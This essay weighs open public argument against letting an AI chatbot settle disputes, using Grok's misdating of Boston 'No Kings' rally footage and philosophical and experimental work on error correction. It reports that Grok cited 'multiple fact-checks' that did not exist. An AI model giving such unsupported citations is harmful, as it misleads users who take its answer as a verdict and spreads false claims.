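# Public argument as decentralised error correction, and what is lost when a model settles disputes

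## Arguing a dispute out and asking a model to settle it

Public argument means giving reasons for and against a claim where anyone may reply. People have long defended it as a way to correct mistakes. In the 2020s people gained another way to end a disagreement, by asking an AI chatbot and accepting its answer. Writers disagree about whether a chatbot can replace public argument and what would be lost if it did. In a quarrel over a crowd in Boston in October 2025, people used both methods on the same video footage.

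### The Boston footage

On 18 October 2025, crowds across the United States protested against President Donald Trump's policies under the slogan "No Kings". The news channel MSNBC broadcast an aerial view of the rally on Boston Common, and the clip spread on the social network X, where some viewers doubted it. Prospect's *Why journalism is our best defence against confidently wrong AI* (2025) reports that a sceptical user uploaded screenshots to Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X, and Grok misidentified them as footage of a 2017 rally. Many others asked and got the same answer. Some replies cited "multiple fact-checks", but That's Nonsense's *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on "fact Checking AI"* (2025) points out that these did not exist.

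The mistake probably came from a draft Community Note. X lets volunteers write these short corrections, which appear under a post only if contributors who have disagreed about earlier notes agree that the new one helps. An automated account named Zesty Walnut Grackle had proposed a note dating the Boston video to 2017, but none of the three links it listed supported that date. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) reports that the note never won approval, but screenshots of it circulated.

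By Sunday, public figures were repeating the claim. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas asked on X why Democrats were passing off a 2017 video as new. Suzanne Downing, a conservative commentator in Alaska, told viewers that Community Notes researchers had used reverse image search to trace the clip to 2017.

Journalists who ran such searches got the opposite result. On Monday Copeland, Ma and Malhotra, of BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking desk, reported that frames from the clip appeared online only after the date of the protest. Old footage that nobody had posted before could also pass that test, so the desk compared the clip with local coverage and found the same signs, tent and stage. Jacobson and Tuquero (2025), in *Ted Cruz said MSNBC footage was from 2017*, used a television monitoring service to confirm that MSNBC had aired the clip at about 11:35 on Saturday morning. That alone doesn't show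 when the clip was filmed, but they also found similar views from the same day on four Boston-area stations and one in New Hampshire. Thompson (2025), in *Fact Check*, found real aerial footage from August 2017 and used landmarks to show that the crowd in it was in a different part of the Common.

Others had reached the same conclusion without the professionals. Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2025) preserves a note in which an X contributor linked to same-day video of the Boston rally. Another contributor marked the note helpful on Sunday evening, about ten hours before the BBC published. The Boston journalist Sue O'Connell remarked, in a piece that appears in Colorado Pols' *Elon Musk's AI Feeds False No Kings Day Denial* (2025), that people who had stood on the Common already knew.

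Grok's replies eventually gave the right date, within hours according to one report and after two days according to another. Some of the replies cited BBC Verify. The automated account behind the draft note also posted an acknowledgement of the error. Cruz's post disappeared, apparently without a correction, while Downing's stayed up. *Case history of a Suzanne Downing lie* (Cole, 2025) reports that by Monday morning people had shared Downing's post more than 700 times and many commenters believed it.

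In a similar episode a month earlier, Grok and a number of X users wrongly claimed that a police video of a "Unite the Kingdom" rally in London was from 2020, according to Full Fact's *No, a Met Police video of the 'Unite the Kingdom' rally* (2025). In that case, the Metropolitan Police were accused of deception.

### Four steps of error correction

The argument over the footage was decentralised, meaning that no single person or body decided which claims people could challenge or when it ended. The BBC could publish its findings but could not make Downing accept them. X's approval rule controlled what appeared under posts but did not apply to screenshots.

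It was also full of contestation, meaning challenges that can change a claim or decision. The accusation against MSNBC was one such challenge, and it was mistaken. Open argument allows bad challenges as well as good ones, so it corrects errors only if something else separates them. Error correction has four steps: challenging a false claim, finding the fault in it, replacing it and keeping the correction. A dispute can stall at any of them.

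An answer becomes a verdict when people take it as ending a dispute. Delegation means accepting a model's verdict instead of arguing the question out, so whether someone has delegated depends on what they do after reading the answer. Users who shared the accusation after reading Grok's reply had delegated, while those who went looking for the 2017 footage had not.

| Step | In the Boston dispute | When the disputants delegate |
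|---|---|---|
| Someone makes a rival claim | Viewers dated the clip to 2017; others replied that it was new | Remains up to the verdict, since a disagreement usually prompts the question |
| Someone finds a fault | Journalists and X users produced same-day footage from other cameras | Drops out, unless the answer comes with evidence and somebody checks it |
| Others accept the finding | Cruz's post disappeared; Downing's stayed up | People accept an answer, and may never see a finding |
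| The correction is kept | Fact-checks stayed online, and Grok's later replies drew on one of them | Varies: a public reply leaves a record, a private chat leaves none for others |

The main loss is in the second row. A model may compare sources before it answers, but the disputants do not, and they might have noticed that a link fails to support the date. How much of this comparison they could still do depends on what the answer contains. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected requests from January and February 2026 in which X users asked Grok to check a post. They had another language model sort the replies by the support each one gave. Only 30.4% named a source or gave a link, while 59.8% referred to unnamed reports or searches and 9.8% gave only a verdict. Readers can follow a link and find a fault themselves, but they could not do this with the unnamed "multiple fact-checks"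 in the Boston replies.

When some people let a model settle a dispute, everyone else can keep arguing. All the corrections in the Boston case came from people who had not accepted Grok's answer, and whose challenges improved it. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026), a study of 169,137 exchanges with Grok from spring 2025, provides some wider evidence that the two practices coexist. How often users asked Grok about a post was not significantly associated with later requests for a Community Note, or with notes that contributors went on to rate helpful. The study cannot establish whether Grok's answers caused anyone to drop a challenge, and it covers the service's first months, when three quarters of the users in the sample asked only once. It does suggest a weakness in the last step, spreading the correction. The median reply from Grok had 44 views, so even a correct answer usually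 reached few people besides the person who asked.

### Evidence, participant and judge

A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, then shape its answers with examples, ratings and instructions. Many chatbots also search the web before replying. The computer scientist Peter Bentley told Copeland and colleagues that a chatbot has only its training data and what it finds online, and generates the most plausible answer from the two. The training data could contain nothing about a protest that had taken place that day, and the material online included a false draft note. Hargadon (2026), in *Truth and AI*, argues that such a system reflects truth only indirectly, to the degree that true statements are also common and consistent in the training text. Hargadon grants that models form internal representations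 that go beyond their training examples, but still concludes that they cannot discern truth. That conclusion is premature, because a training method aimed at prediction may yield accurate answers or poor ones, and only measuring them can show which.

People use models in disputes in three different ways, and the objections to one often fail against another.

A model can be a source of evidence. Somebody arguing about the Boston clip might ask for links to other stations' coverage, or for a description of where the 2017 crowd stood, and then check for themselves. Hargadon recommends using models this way, by asking for the strongest case for and against a claim, putting the question to several models from different companies, and investigating the points where they disagree. The person still has to find the fault and show it to others.

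A model can also take part in an argument by making claims that people judge, as the AI bot Zesty Walnut Grackle does on X's Community Notes. Mantzarlis (2025), in *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes*, counted 1,143 notes from this account between 1 September and mid-November 2025. Human raters and X's scoring system found 174 of them helpful, more than for any other contributor, but only about 15% of what the bot wrote. The most successful human contributor had 105 helpful notes out of 443, or about 24%. The bot's Boston note was wrong, and the approval procedure kept it from appearing under the post.

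Calling on a model may also benefit public argument. People who correct strangers in public often get abuse for it, and some give up. Caramancion (2026), in *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X*, looked at 100 corrections on five heated topics, some made directly by a person and some by calling on Grok. Within a day, 72% of the direct corrections had drawn at least one personal attack, and none of those made through Grok had. The sample is small, the people who call on Grok may differ from those who write their own replies, and people can reject a correction without insulting anyone. Still, if the effect is real, a model could bring people into arguments they would otherwise have stayed out of.

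Finally, people can use a model's answer to end an argument. Hargadon describes people who paste a chatbot's answer into an online debate as if that settled it. Henderson, in *There is no oracle*, reports the same habit and cites a CNN commentator who posted a false ChatGPT list of presidents who had pardoned close relatives. When challenged, the commentator told critics to take it up with ChatGPT. This reply deflects the challenge as well as the blame, because it leaves critics with nobody who will defend the claim or withdraw it.

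A request seldom shows whether the user wants the model to settle a dispute or to help them continue it. Someone who asks "Is this true?" may be starting an inquiry or ending one. Bobek and colleagues classed 36.6% of the exchanges they studied as requests for information, 17.8% as verification and 12.5% as debate. The debate group includes requests for supporting arguments as well as questions such as "Who is right?", which ask the model to judge.

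In Boston the uses overlapped, and a claim gained authority at each stage without anyone having tested it. An automated participant proposed a note, and Grok's replies used the draft as evidence while it was still waiting for human judgement. Users took those replies as a verdict. Screenshots of the draft and the verdict together looked like two sources agreeing, when one had probably come from the other.

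Most of the disagreement is about using a model as a judge. Hargadon, a sharp critic of that role, uses models constantly for the other purposes. Williams (2026), in *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?*, likewise accepts AI as one more intermediary among the many people who pass on and dispute expert knowledge, but opposes a central arrangement in which AI, as the supposedly superior intermediary, regulates the rest. Williams objects that the justification for this arrangement is circular. To know that the items a system flags as false really are false, its designers must know that the system is reliable, but to know that it is reliable, they must know that the flagged items are false. Williams allows a way out where somebody has independent access to the facts. People had plenty of such access in the Boston dispute, since other cameras had filmed the same crowd. Arguments about the effects of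 a policy or the causes of a war rarely have such independent evidence, so a wrong verdict is much harder to catch.

Supporters of public argument say it corrects errors without anyone in charge, because it exposes rival accounts to people with the motive and knowledge to find fault with them. Those who favour asking a model say that it has been trained on more text than any disputant could read, and will often give a better answer than the argument would have reached, and sooner. Critics reply that the model's answer depends on choices people have already made about which texts it learned from, how heavily each source counted and what its developer regarded as a good answer. When a model settles the dispute, they argue, these choices replace the challenges that people would have made in public.

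## The argument that open debate corrects errors, premise by premise

People were defending public argument long before anyone could ask a chatbot. Their case has five premises, though the writers who supplied them did not set them out together in this form:

1. Anyone may be wrong, and nobody can tell from the inside where.
2. Different people err in different places.
3. For any given fault, somebody has the knowledge to find it and a motive to look.
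4. Under criticism, true claims fare better than false ones on average.
5. People keep the corrections.

The conclusion is that an open process finds errors that no appointed judge would find, whether the judge is a censor, a committee of experts or a model. The strong version is that, given free debate, true claims eventually drive out false ones. The weak version is that a false belief may last a long time, but somebody can still challenge it and show what is wrong. The philosopher Karl Popper, in *On Sources of Knowledge and Ignorance*, attributes the strong version to the poet John Milton and contrasts it with the humbler view of Erasmus, Locke, Voltaire and John Stuart Mill, who defended tolerance on the ground that everyone makes mistakes.

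### Anyone may be wrong

The first premise comes from the second chapter of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill argues that people who silence an opinion because they are sure it is false have confused being certain with being right: "All silencing of discussion is an assumption of infallibility." Everyone admits to being fallible in general, but few doubt any particular belief they feel sure of. Those who distrust their own judgement usually fall back on what "the world" thinks, meaning their own party, church or class. They are not troubled that the same causes that made them Anglicans in London would have made them Buddhists in Peking.

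Mill's most striking example is the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, whom Mill considered the gentlest of rulers and the person of his age best placed to recognise the merits of Christianity. Yet Marcus authorised the persecution of Christians because he sincerely believed their religion would break society apart. Mill concludes that nobody should punish opinions unless they claim to be wiser and better than Marcus Aurelius.

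Popper adds that people make mistakes collectively as well as individually, but he doesn't think this is a reason for despair. An error falls short of the truth, so anyone who admits to errors accepts that there is a truth. People get closer to it by persistently looking for their own mistakes and one another's. Popper therefore wants philosophers to ask how people can hope to detect and eliminate error, instead of asking which source of knowledge deserves final trust.

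The American journalist Jonathan Rauch has turned the same idea into a rule for institutions. The Washington Examiner's *How to seek truth* reports the rule as "no one gets the final say", so people can be confident in a claim only while others are free to try to debunk it.

Few people think governments should stop levying taxes or fighting wars because their judgements may be mistaken. The main objection, which Mill anticipated, is that governments may by the same reasoning suppress opinions they have carefully judged to be false and dangerous. Mill replies that presuming an opinion true because nobody has refuted it, despite every opportunity, is very different from assuming its truth in order to prevent anyone from refuting it. Critics remain free to document the damage done by a bad tax, but a government that bans criticism loses the means of discovering that the ban was a mistake.

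This is a good reply to censors, but it has less force against models, because a chatbot's verdict silences nobody. Mill defines the assumption of infallibility as deciding a question for others without letting them hear the other side, and someone who privately accepts Grok's answer does not do this. Mill does discuss a practice closer to delegation, in which ordinary people trust specialists to have answered all the objections. He worries separately about people who don't know the grounds for their beliefs, but he sets that aside here and grants the proposal for the sake of argument. Even then, he argues, somebody has to state the objections, and the objectors need a chance to show that the answers are bad. On this argument, people may defer as long as others keep arguing.

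The second half of the premise is too strong. People do catch some of their own mistakes, by rechecking a sum or noticing that two of their beliefs conflict, and Popper recommended self-criticism alongside criticism of others. But the argument requires only the weaker claim that some errors survive self-criticism, which is hard to dispute.

### People err in different places

In a passage that Merion West quotes, Rauch asks only that the members of a community have different biases, "so that I see your mistakes and you see mine". He does not expect them to be free of bias. Mill had made a similar point about individuals, writing that a person can approach knowledge of a whole subject only by hearing what people of every variety of opinion can say about it.

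Simple arithmetic shows how much depends on this premise. Suppose 200 people read a claim and each has a 2% chance of noticing the fault in it, independently of the others. The chance that all of them miss it is 0.98^200, or about 1.8%. One person who notices can start a correction, whereas a majority vote would need 101. But if all 200 rely on a source that hides the fault, they will all miss it, and adding more readers who rely on the same source won't help.

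In practice people are far from independent. Klutsey and Rauch's *Defending the Constitution of Knowledge* describes a 1951 experiment in which a group of eight people were shown a line and asked which of three other lines had the same length. The answer was obvious, and people who did the task alone got it right. But seven of the eight were working with the experimenter, and all seven gave the same wrong answer before the real subject answered. Subjects repeated the wrong answer in about a third of the trials, and 75% did so at least once. Some said afterwards that they had known better and gone along with the group. Others had wondered whether they were seeing an optical illusion.

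Rauch regards the experiment as evidence that people take beliefs from their group, often without noticing. But the subjects could see the right line, and even against seven unanimous companions they named it about two times in three. So people can hold the differing views that the second premise needs even when pressure keeps them from voicing those views.

The premise is therefore better understood as a condition that only some debates meet. In a passage that appears in The Bulwark's *The Limits of Liberal Science*, Rauch writes that the network will correct errors provided that people follow its rules, hold each other accountable and have viewpoints that are "many and diverse". The many X users who relied on Grok for the date of the Boston footage did not meet this condition, because they had all consulted the same system and so repeated its mistake.

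### Somebody knows, and has a reason to look

The third premise draws mainly on an essay about economic planning, *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, by the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945). Hayek argued that the knowledge an economy depends on never exists in one place. Separate individuals hold it as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge". Much of it concerns particular times and places, such as an idle machine, surplus stock or a ship about to sail half empty, and practically everyone has some useful knowledge of this kind that others lack. Statistics cannot convey all of it to a central office, because officials compile them by grouping items that differ in location or quality, and those differences may matter to a decision.

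This implies that in public argument, nobody can say in advance who will know what is wrong with a claim. The people who had stood on Boston Common that Saturday had this kind of knowledge, but nobody would have thought to appoint them as judges beforehand.

The analogy between markets and debate is only partial, though. In a market, prices pass knowledge on. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers all over the world use less of it without needing to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal. Debate has no equivalent of price, so whoever knows of a fault has to explain it, and other people have to understand the explanation and believe it. Hayek also emphasised, as Goldman and Cox (1996) point out in *Speech, Truth, and the Free Market for Ideas*, that prices give people only the information they need to act on, not the causes of the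 change. So Hayek's essay supports the claim that knowledge of faults is scattered among many people, but it does not show that debate will bring that knowledge together.

Hayek also concedes that a body of suitably chosen experts may have the best scientific knowledge available, although the problem is then how to choose them. This matters for the comparison with models because they learn from the published record. On a question that textbooks answer well, the public may know little that a good judge does not. The third premise is strongest when the relevant facts are recent, local or unpublished.

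Rauch's second rule, that nobody has personal authority, limits what even a well-chosen expert can claim. Anyone should be able to check a claim by retracing the steps that led to it. Linus Pauling's Nobel Prize in chemistry did not exempt his claims about vitamin C from scrutiny. Comment's *Beyond the Constitution of Knowledge* finds both rules in an earlier book, *Kindly Inquisitors*.

Somebody who knows of a fault still needs a reason to point it out. Hayek's traders profit from what they know. For scholars, *The Constitution of Knowledge* (Rauch, 2018) lists other incentives, namely publication, professorships, promotions and prizes. Rivalry also helps. Rauch told Klutsey that many scientists are dogmatic and never change their minds, but that this does little harm as long as they have to persuade other people. Mill valued one-sided advocates because they are usually the most energetic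 and the most likely to force people to notice a neglected truth. He also wanted people to hear objections from those who believe them, rather than from teachers who state them only to refute them.

The most serious problem for this premise is that the person who knows may have no reason to speak, or no means of being heard. A correction benefits everyone who reads it, whether or not they helped to produce it, so people acting only in their own interest will produce too few. People may also be punished for speaking. Mill thought that social stigma suppressed opinions in Victorian England more effectively than the law did, and wrote that people who needed the goodwill of others to earn a living might as well be in prison as lose that goodwill. Rauch makes a similar complaint about present-day campaigns that threaten people's jobs, reputations and friendships over what they have said. Goldman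 and Cox observe that power and influence can affect who gets to speak, as well as what they risk by speaking.

Institutions can partly address this by recruiting critics. Newsrooms pay editors to question their reporters, and Mill admired the Catholic Church's practice of hearing a "devil's advocate" before declaring anyone a saint. But somebody has to decide which claims get an official critic and how much effort the critic should make. The third premise is therefore only partly right. Somebody usually knows about the fault, but whether other people hear of it depends on how a society treats those who object.

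### Do true claims do better under criticism?

Mill believed that wrong opinions "gradually yield to fact and argument" because people correct their mistakes through discussion and experience together. He thought experience alone was not enough, since the meaning of very few facts is clear without discussion. The blog Why Evolution Is True's *Does free speech create a “marketplace of ideas”* (2025) criticises Mill for leaving out evidence. That is unfair to the chapter quoted here, in which Mill requires people to bring facts as well as arguments before the mind.

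The fourth premise is best known through the metaphor of a market. Ingber's *Marketplace of Ideas* (1984) traces the image of competing ideas to Milton and Mill, and credits Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes with introducing it into American law. In 1919 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of a group of antiwar activists in *Abrams v. United States*. Holmes dissented, and wrote that the best test of truth is the power of a thought to "get itself accepted in the competition of the market".

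Goldman and Cox tested the market metaphor against economic theory. They consider the thesis that people will possess more truth in total if only market forces regulate speech, with no rules from government or from private bodies outside the market. They conclude that the thesis fails, partly because it rests on a confusion about what markets maximise. A perfectly competitive market is efficient at giving buyers what they want, given what they can pay. It does not maximise the output of any particular product, and true belief is only one of the things people want from what they read. If readers prefer entertainment or reassurance, publishers competing for them have a reason to supply it.

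Buyers of information also have unusual difficulty judging what they have bought. Someone who buys a kettle soon learns whether it boils water, but a reader does not know in advance what a source will say and, as Goldman and Cox point out, may be unable to tell afterwards whether it was true. Such a reader cannot reliably reward accurate sources or drop inaccurate ones.

Economists have described a situation in which competition brings out the truth. If buyers assume the worst about any seller who stays silent, every seller whose product is better than that has a reason to disclose its quality. Goldman and Cox stress that this works only if buyers can verify what sellers disclose and somebody penalises lies, and they doubt that these conditions are common. Lawmakers seem to share the doubt even about ordinary commerce. *The Worst Test of Truth*, an article in the Tulane Law Review, points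 out that fraud and securities laws regulate information more aggressively in markets than elsewhere, on the assumption that markets are particularly bad at identifying the truth.

None of this makes a case for letting the state decide. Goldman and Cox note that governments are not always disinterested and may not be competent judges of truth either. Their article ends by comparing the open market for ideas with an adversarial system of discourse, such as a court, where opposing sides present their cases under rules of evidence and a jury decides. They remark that the market has nothing corresponding to the jury.

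Rauch has a similar reservation about the metaphor. He told Klutsey that saying knowledge comes out of a marketplace of ideas is like saying policy comes out of a marketplace of votes. The metaphor leaves out the institutions in between. In journalism and science, these include editors who ask whether a reporter has checked a story, journals that require authors to cite their sources, and customs that discourage personal insults. Rauch expects that without such structure, people will follow their groups and confirm each other's beliefs.

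The critique therefore refutes the idea that competition alone favours truth, but it is compatible with a narrower version of the fourth premise. True claims should have an advantage where the audience can check the disputants' claims and where disputants suffer consequences if they are caught in a falsehood. The first condition held in the Boston dispute, because anyone could compare the clip with footage from other cameras. The second held only weakly, since Downing left the false post up.

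Even where true claims have an advantage, false ones may outnumber them. Rauch wrote in 2018 that accurate reporting costs orders of magnitude more to produce than disinformation. This mattered less when all publishing was expensive. The *Weekly World News*, an American tabloid that ran stories about a "bat child", had to pay writers, artists, printers and shops, while the Associated Press could spread the cost of real reporting over newspapers around the world. Social media removed most of the cost of distributing falsehoods, and advertising that paid by the page view made them profitable. Rauch also describes the "firehose of falsehood", a tactic of making false claims so fast that ten more are circulating by the time anybody has refuted the first. Refuting a claim also means repeating it, which may reinforce it in people's minds.

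A made-up example shows why the number of false claims matters. Suppose that critics discredit 80% of false claims and mistakenly discredit 10% of true ones, so the fourth premise holds by a wide margin. If people make 100 true claims and 100 false ones, 90 true and 20 false claims survive, so 82% of the survivors are true. Now suppose that false claims are so easy to make that there are 900 of them for every 100 true ones. Then 90 true and 180 false claims survive. Criticism has reduced the share of false claims from nine tenths to two thirds, but most of what people still believe is false. Critics with limited time would also be unlikely to discredit 80% of so many false claims.

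Rauch answers that nobody needs to refute everything, because knowledge passes through a funnel. Anyone may put a hypothesis in at the wide end without being punished, but a claim gets into textbooks, courtrooms or front pages only if it survives testing. Others are free to ignore people who won't submit their claims for checking, which saves critics a great deal of work. Rauch admits that this does not always succeed, because nobody can ignore false claims made by an American president.

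It also reintroduces judgement, because editors, referees and professional bodies decide which claims deserve attention, and they may choose badly. The Bulwark's reviewer objects that Rauch claims not to privilege particular ideas while insisting that this community's rules are the only route to knowledge. The objection is partly fair, because Rauch does privilege a procedure, and that procedure gives some people more influence than others. But unlike a single judge, the procedure involves many editors and journals, so someone rejected by one can try another. This protects against bad choices only to the extent that the editors and journals judge differently.

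The people who take part in an argument may benefit from it least. Mill acknowledges that free discussion often makes sects more extreme, because partisans reject a truth more violently when it comes from an opponent. He thinks the benefit goes to "the calmer and more disinterested bystander". Experiments can test whether arguing makes people more accurate on average, but Mill had none to draw on.

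### Keeping the corrections

Finding errors could not produce lasting knowledge if people had to reopen every question every day. Rauch answers that a claim that has withstood many tests by many people acquires a heavy presumption in its favour, which only important new evidence could overturn, so nobody has to keep proving that gravity exists. Mill likewise expected the number of undisputed doctrines to grow as humanity improved, and thought one could almost measure human well-being by the number and importance of the truths that people no longer contested.

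But Mill also supplies the best evidence against this premise. Mill calls the saying that truth always triumphs over persecution a pleasant falsehood that all experience refutes. By Mill's count, the Reformation broke out at least twenty times before Luther, and the authorities put it down each time. They later rooted out Protestantism in Spain, Italy, Flanders and the Austrian empire. Mill says people are no more zealous for truth than they often are for error, and enough legal or even social punishment will generally stop the spread of either. Truth's one real advantage is that people will usually rediscover it over the ages, until it reappears at a time when it can grow strong enough to withstand suppression.

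These examples are less clear than Mill suggests, since Protestants and Catholics still disagree about which of them was suppressing the truth. But they show that the power to suppress a doctrine does not depend on whether it is false. Rediscovery is also slow. Mill speaks of truths thrown back for centuries, and people in the meantime go without them.

Corrections can also fail to spread when nobody is persecuted for making them. Goldman and Cox cite a 1995 study of physics journals by Thomsen and Resnik, which found that printed error notices did not appear to be very effective in stopping the original mistakes from spreading. Physics has expert readers, permanent records and strong norms of accuracy, so there is little reason to expect corrections to work better in other fields.

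Mill describes a subtler loss. He argues that on most contested subjects, neither side has the whole truth. When opinion changes, people usually exchange one partial truth for another, and the new one is better mainly because it is more useful at the time. Mill thought eighteenth-century admirers of civilisation were nearer the truth than Rousseau, who attacked it, but that Rousseau's work contained truths about simplicity and artificial manners that they had neglected. A public that simply replaced one view with the other would have corrected some errors and introduced new ones.

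So the fifth premise, like the second, holds only under some conditions. Corrections last where somebody keeps a record and later readers consult it. Even then, someone who came across Downing's post might not have seen a fact-check.

### Which version of the claim survives

These objections refute the strong claim that truth wins. Mill's history of persecution provides counterexamples. Even without persecution, Goldman and Cox's analysis removes the main theoretical reason for expecting truth to win, and the ease of producing falsehoods is a reason to expect that it often will not. People can reject the strong claim and still support free speech. A writer for FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, notes that some bad ideas, such as the flat Earth theory, seem to persist whatever the evidence against them, but defends free speech because it lets people find out what others really think.

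The weak claim, that errors stay open to correction, is harder to defeat. It can hold even if audiences prefer comforting falsehoods and a mistake lasts for generations, as long as somebody who finds the fault can say so and has some chance of being heard. Objections about conformity and unequal power do threaten it, because they concern whether anyone will make the challenge. Easily produced falsehoods also threaten it once they take up so much attention that nobody notices a sound objection. Even if the weak claim is true, the correction may come too late for somebody who has to decide tonight whether to take a medicine.

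How much confidence a surviving belief deserves depends on how hard people have tried to refute it. Mill wrote that our best-founded beliefs have no safeguard except "a standing invitation to the whole world to prove them unfounded". In his view, we have done the best we can if nobody accepts the invitation, or if somebody does and fails. But a failed attempt justifies more confidence than no attempt. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and critics never discredit a true one. If they would expose a false claim nine times out of ten, the claim's survival raises the probability that it is true from 50% to about 91%. If they would expose it only one time in ten, the probability rises to about 53%. If nobody looks, it stays at 50%.

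When a model settles a dispute, anyone may still take up Mill's invitation to challenge the verdict, but fewer people may do so. If most people stop looking for faults once they have an answer, the fact that nobody has refuted it becomes weaker evidence that it is right.

The conclusion about appointed judges needs a similar qualification, because a judge can read what the critics have written. Grok's later replies about Boston, for example, drew on the BBC's findings. An open process has little advantage over a judge who takes in every correction critics produce. But such a judge depends on the critics, and will stop improving in this way if they leave the arguing to the judge.

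## When people who argue get closer to the truth

In 1785, more than seventy years before *On Liberty* appeared, the French mathematician and philosopher the Marquis de Condorcet worked out how likely a majority is to be right when each voter is only fairly reliable, a result that bears on the case for debate. Researchers have since watched people argue about logic puzzles, quantities and politics, and have simulated communities of scientists who share their results. Argument improved accuracy in many of these studies but not all, and the exceptions help identify what the case for open debate depends on.

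### When a majority is probably right

Condorcet's jury theorem is about a group that chooses between two answers, one of which is right. There are n voters, an odd number so that ties cannot occur. Each has the same probability p of choosing the right answer, and they vote independently, so one person's mistake makes nobody else's more likely. The probability P that the majority is right is:

P = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summing over k from (n + 1)/2 to n

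Here k is the number of voters who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n. The sum adds the chances of every outcome in which more than half the voters are right. According to the theorem, as the group grows, P rises towards 1 if p is above one half and falls towards 0 if p is below one half.

If three voters are each right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³, or 21.6%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 43.2%. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. The table gives results for larger groups and for voters who are each right 40% of the time.

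| Number of voters | Majority right if each voter is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each voter is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 35.2% |
| 11 | about 75% | about 25% |
| 101 | about 98% | about 2% |

Adding voters magnifies whatever tendency they already have. On a question where most people share a misconception, a large vote is almost certain to be wrong, and a single voter chosen at random is more likely to be right.

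The assumption of independence is even more demanding. Suppose that with probability c, all 101 voters copy one source that is right 60% of the time, and that otherwise they judge independently. The majority is then right with probability 0.6c + 0.98(1 − c). If c is 0.5, this comes to 79%. Adding more voters could not raise it above 80%, because they would all still copy a wrong answer a fifth of the time.

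This crowd is more accurate than a single judge who is right 90% of the time only when c is below about 0.21. So people who are individually much less reliable than an expert can beat the expert by voting, as long as they rely on a common source in less than about a fifth of cases.

Even a minority of copiers can make the majority much less accurate. If 21 of the 101 voters always copy the same source and the other 80 judge for themselves, the majority is right only about 71% of the time. When the source is wrong, all 21 copiers vote wrong, so at least 51 of the other 80 voters have to be right for the majority to be right.

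Dietrich and Spiekermann argue in *Jury Theorems* (2016) that voters' competence and independence are fundamentally in tension. People who read the same good evidence are more likely to be right, but they will go wrong together if it misleads them. Discussion can have both effects. In *Supplement to Jury Theorems* (2021), they illustrate how deliberation might raise everyone's competence above one half, the threshold above which larger groups are more reliable. But people who have talked to one another no longer err independently, so Condorcet's formula does not apply to them, and only experiments can show whether they should talk before they vote.

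### What reasons add to a vote

A vote gives someone who guessed the same weight as someone who has a proof. Suppose one person in five can solve a puzzle alone. In a group of five, a majority would have the right answer only about 6% of the time. But if anyone who solves the puzzle can convince the others, the group needs only one solver, and the chance of having at least one is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%.

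Psychologists have found results of roughly this size with the Wason selection task. In a typical version, participants see four cards showing E, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They have to say which cards they must turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Many people choose E and 4, but the right answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. In 1998, David Moshman and Molly Geil found that 70% to 80% of people got this right after discussing it in small groups, compared with 10% to 20% of people working alone. Others have since found smaller improvements. Boris Maciejovsky and David Budescu found success rates of 9% for individuals and 50% for groups in 2007, and Hugo Mercier and others found 20% and 63% in 2016.

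Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, used other puzzles to test whether people with the right answer persuade others simply by sounding more confident. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the question is how much the ball costs. (People tend to say 10 cents, but the answer is 5.) The researchers asked 42 students in Paris to solve three such problems, then showed them an argument that an earlier participant had given. The argument was printed on a sheet, without any tone of voice or expression of certainty. Students with a wrong answer switched in 18 of the 40 cases in which they read an argument for the right one. No student switched in the 35 cases in which they had the right answer and read an argument for a wrong one.

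A larger online experiment used a puzzle about three people. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Most people reply that nobody can tell without knowing whether Linda is married. After reading a single argument for the correct answer, 39% of those who had given the usual wrong answer changed their minds. Those who had been surest of their answer were no less likely to change it. When the researchers altered the puzzle so that the same argument no longer worked, it misled only one of the 26 people who had answered correctly.

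They then gave the original puzzle to 98 Swiss students, first individually and then in groups of three to five. The share who got it right rose from 22% to 63%. In 11 of the 22 groups analysed, at least one member had found the answer alone, and all 11 groups adopted it. In five of these groups, a single student persuaded companions who had all agreed on the wrong answer. Three other groups worked out the answer together although no member had done so alone. The researchers left out a group that had reasonably objected to the standard answer because a widower may be neither married nor unmarried.

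Those five Swiss students faced a unanimous and mistaken group, like the subjects of the 1951 line experiment, but they could explain their answers rather than only announce them. Claidière, Trouche and Mercier compared the two conditions directly in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*. The counter-intuitive answer to a reasoning problem spread through large groups when people could discuss it, but spread little or not at all when they could only show one another their answers.

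A right answer can also spread without discussion. In *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?*, Maciejovsky and Budescu replaced conversation about the Wason task with competitive auctions, in which participants had conflicting interests. People learned as much from the auctions as others did from group discussion, and could apply what they learned to new problems. The researchers attribute this to pooled information and feedback from the payoffs. But an experimenter has to know the answer already to pay people for being right, and in a real dispute nobody knows it in advance.

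Mercier and the anthropologist Dan Sperber argue that people reason much better together because the main function of reasoning is to exchange arguments with others. When people produce reasons, they look mostly for ones that support their own side, and they don't look very hard. They are stricter about reasons that others offer. Mercier and Sperber told ProSocial World (2018) that in successful groups the production of reasons is "still biased and lazy", and that these groups succeed because of how their members evaluate reasons. Someone thinking alone has nobody to reject their weak arguments, whereas in a disagreement each side searches for its own best case and the other side tests it. Mercier infers that the more debate and conflict of opinion there is, the better the outcome.

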